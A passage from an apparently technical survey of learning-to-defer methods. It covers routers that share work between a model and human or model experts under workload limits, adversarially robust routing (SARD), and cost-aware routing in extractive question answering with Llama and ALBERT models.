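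The experiments tested the algorithm with Qwen language models on two sets of mathematics problems and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Across 50,000 medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts finished each review before the next round, but it was essential for keeping regret low when reviews took longer. The experiments don't address the choice between experts, because the algorithm treats them as a single pool that is never wrong.

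### Missing answers and workload limits

A router that always picks the most accurate radiologist may give that person too much work. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. They argue that fees are a poor way to share out work, because the radiologists probably earn similar salaries and finding the right fees takes many attempts.

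They also tried adding a penalty for missing a workload target. On CIFAR-100, where the target was for the model to handle 20% of cases, a penalty weight of 1 left the model with no cases, and a weight of 50 gave it all of them. They searched between these values but didn't find a weight that led to successful training.

Their own method can be trained when each expert has answered only part of the data. It uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The E-step estimates which agent should take each training case and how the experts who didn't answer it would have responded. The M-step refits the router, the classifier and a model of each expert to these estimates. Developers who already have a classifier can include it as a fixed agent, which gives a two-stage version.

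The E-step applies workload limits as a minimum and maximum average share for each agent. The algorithm finds the probabilities that satisfy these limits and are closest to its original estimates. In effect, it multiplies each agent's probability by a factor that is specific to that agent and constant across cases, then rescales.

Suppose there are two agents and two cases, and the estimated probabilities that expert 1 should answer are 0.9 and 0.6. To bring the average down from 0.75 to 0.5, the algorithm chooses a factor of 0.27 and multiplies expert 1's odds by it in both cases, which gives probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. Expert 1 remains the first choice only in the first case, where the original preference was stronger.

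However, the limits apply to average probabilities during training. If the router gave expert 1 a probability of 0.6 on every case and then always chose the agent with the highest probability, expert 1 would get every case. The method also maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the training data rather than optimising a surrogate for the deferral loss, so the consistency bounds in the previous sections don't apply to it.

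The CIFAR-100 experiments used two simulated experts, each right on ten groups of classes and wrong half the time on the other ten. 30%, 50% or 70% of the experts' answers were removed. Other experiments used medical images with answers from real experts, such as the eight annotators of MiceBone, who were each right about 80% to 85% of the time. Overall, the method matched or beat earlier ones.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) estimates the experts' errors from past data and then looks for the best assignment of cases within each expert's workload limit.

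### Inputs that someone has altered

A router is a trained model, so small changes to an input can change its choice of agent. Someone might exploit this to make the system less accurate or to overload an expert. An agent paid per case would also gain from receiving more cases. Protecting the predictor and the experts doesn't solve the problem, because the router could still send them the wrong cases even if each answers as well as before.

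Montreuil and colleagues address this in their 2025 paper on adversarial robustness, using the general costs from the multi-task setting. They start from the form of the deferral loss in which passing over agent *j* incurs the weight τ_j. They then replace each indicator with its worst value over all inputs within a distance γ of the original:

$$\sup_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\gamma}\mathbf{1}\{r(x')\neq j\}.$$

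If the router makes the same choice everywhere within that distance, the robust loss equals the ordinary deferral loss. Otherwise, it can exceed the loss that any single altered input could cause, because it takes the worst altered input separately for each agent. Suppose the predictor's loss is 0.2, the only expert's loss is 0.5, and small changes to the input can make the router choose either one. The robust loss is then 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, although no single change can raise the system's actual loss above 0.5.

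The SARD algorithm trains with a smooth loss that rewards a clear margin. An agent's term in the loss reaches zero only when its score exceeds the others by a set amount for every altered input within the allowed distance. This surrogate is provably consistent for the robust deferral loss. In experiments on classification, regression and combined tasks, altered inputs seriously harmed the performance of existing two-stage routers, while SARD continued to perform well.

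This guarantee covers only changes within the distance the developers chose for training. A robust router may also perform poorly on ordinary inputs. For example, a router that sends everything to one expert is immune to such changes, but its loss is that expert's average cost.

### Question answering with language models

In extractive question answering, a system finds the exact words in a passage that answer a question. In *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model that can run on a phone, as the base predictor. The experts were ALBERT-Base and ALBERT-XXL, both specialised in this task. The router was a version of TinyBERT with 4.39 million parameters, 0.35% as many as the predictor.

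An answer consists of a start position and an end position. The router scores every agent separately for each position, using the cost-sum weights from regression, and sends the question to the agent with the highest total score.

The paper claims that this choice converges to the agent with the lowest total cost, but that is not true in general with the logistic loss it uses. With two agents, the scores behave like logarithms of costs, so adding them compares products of costs. Suppose the predictor's expected costs are 0.05 for the start and 0.55 for the end, and an expert's are 0.20 for each. The expert's total is lower, 0.40 against 0.60, but the predictor's product is lower, 0.0275 against 0.04. Even an ideally trained router would therefore leave the question with the predictor.

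This is probably rare, because an agent that finds one end of an answer usually finds the other. Developers could avoid it by adding the two costs and training one router on the sum.

The experiments used three public data sets, SQuADv1, SQuADv2 and TriviaQA, and measured exact match, the share of answers that are right word for word. The system needed at most a quarter as much computation per point of exact match as running the larger Llama-3-8B on every question, with comparable accuracy. As the penalties for consulting agents rose, the router used agents with lower penalties and exact match fell gradually.

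Much of this saving may come from the specialists rather than the router, because ALBERT models are built for finding answers in a passage and Llama-3-8B is not. The router's deferral loss was much lower than that of random allocation at every fee on all three data sets, which is better evidence that the router learned something.

The authors also compared their loss with three earlier routers in a simpler setting, with ALBERT-Base as the predictor and ALBERT-XXL as the only expert. With no fee, all four systems reached 84.2% exact match on SQuADv1. With a fee, the authors report exact match divided by cost:

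| Fee | New loss | Earlier routers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.16 | 3.36–3.37 |
| 0.50 | 3.04 | 1.68 |

The earlier routers' figures equal 0.84 divided by the fee, which is what sending every question to the expert would give. The new loss evidently does better, but its figures are hard to explain. Doubling the fee should halve the ratio if the system behaves the same way, and reduce it by less if the system responds by deferring fewer questions at similar accuracy. Instead, the ratio fell to exactly a quarter. Either the system deferred more often at the higher fee or the cost was calculated in some other way, so these figures are a poor guide to how much the router would save.
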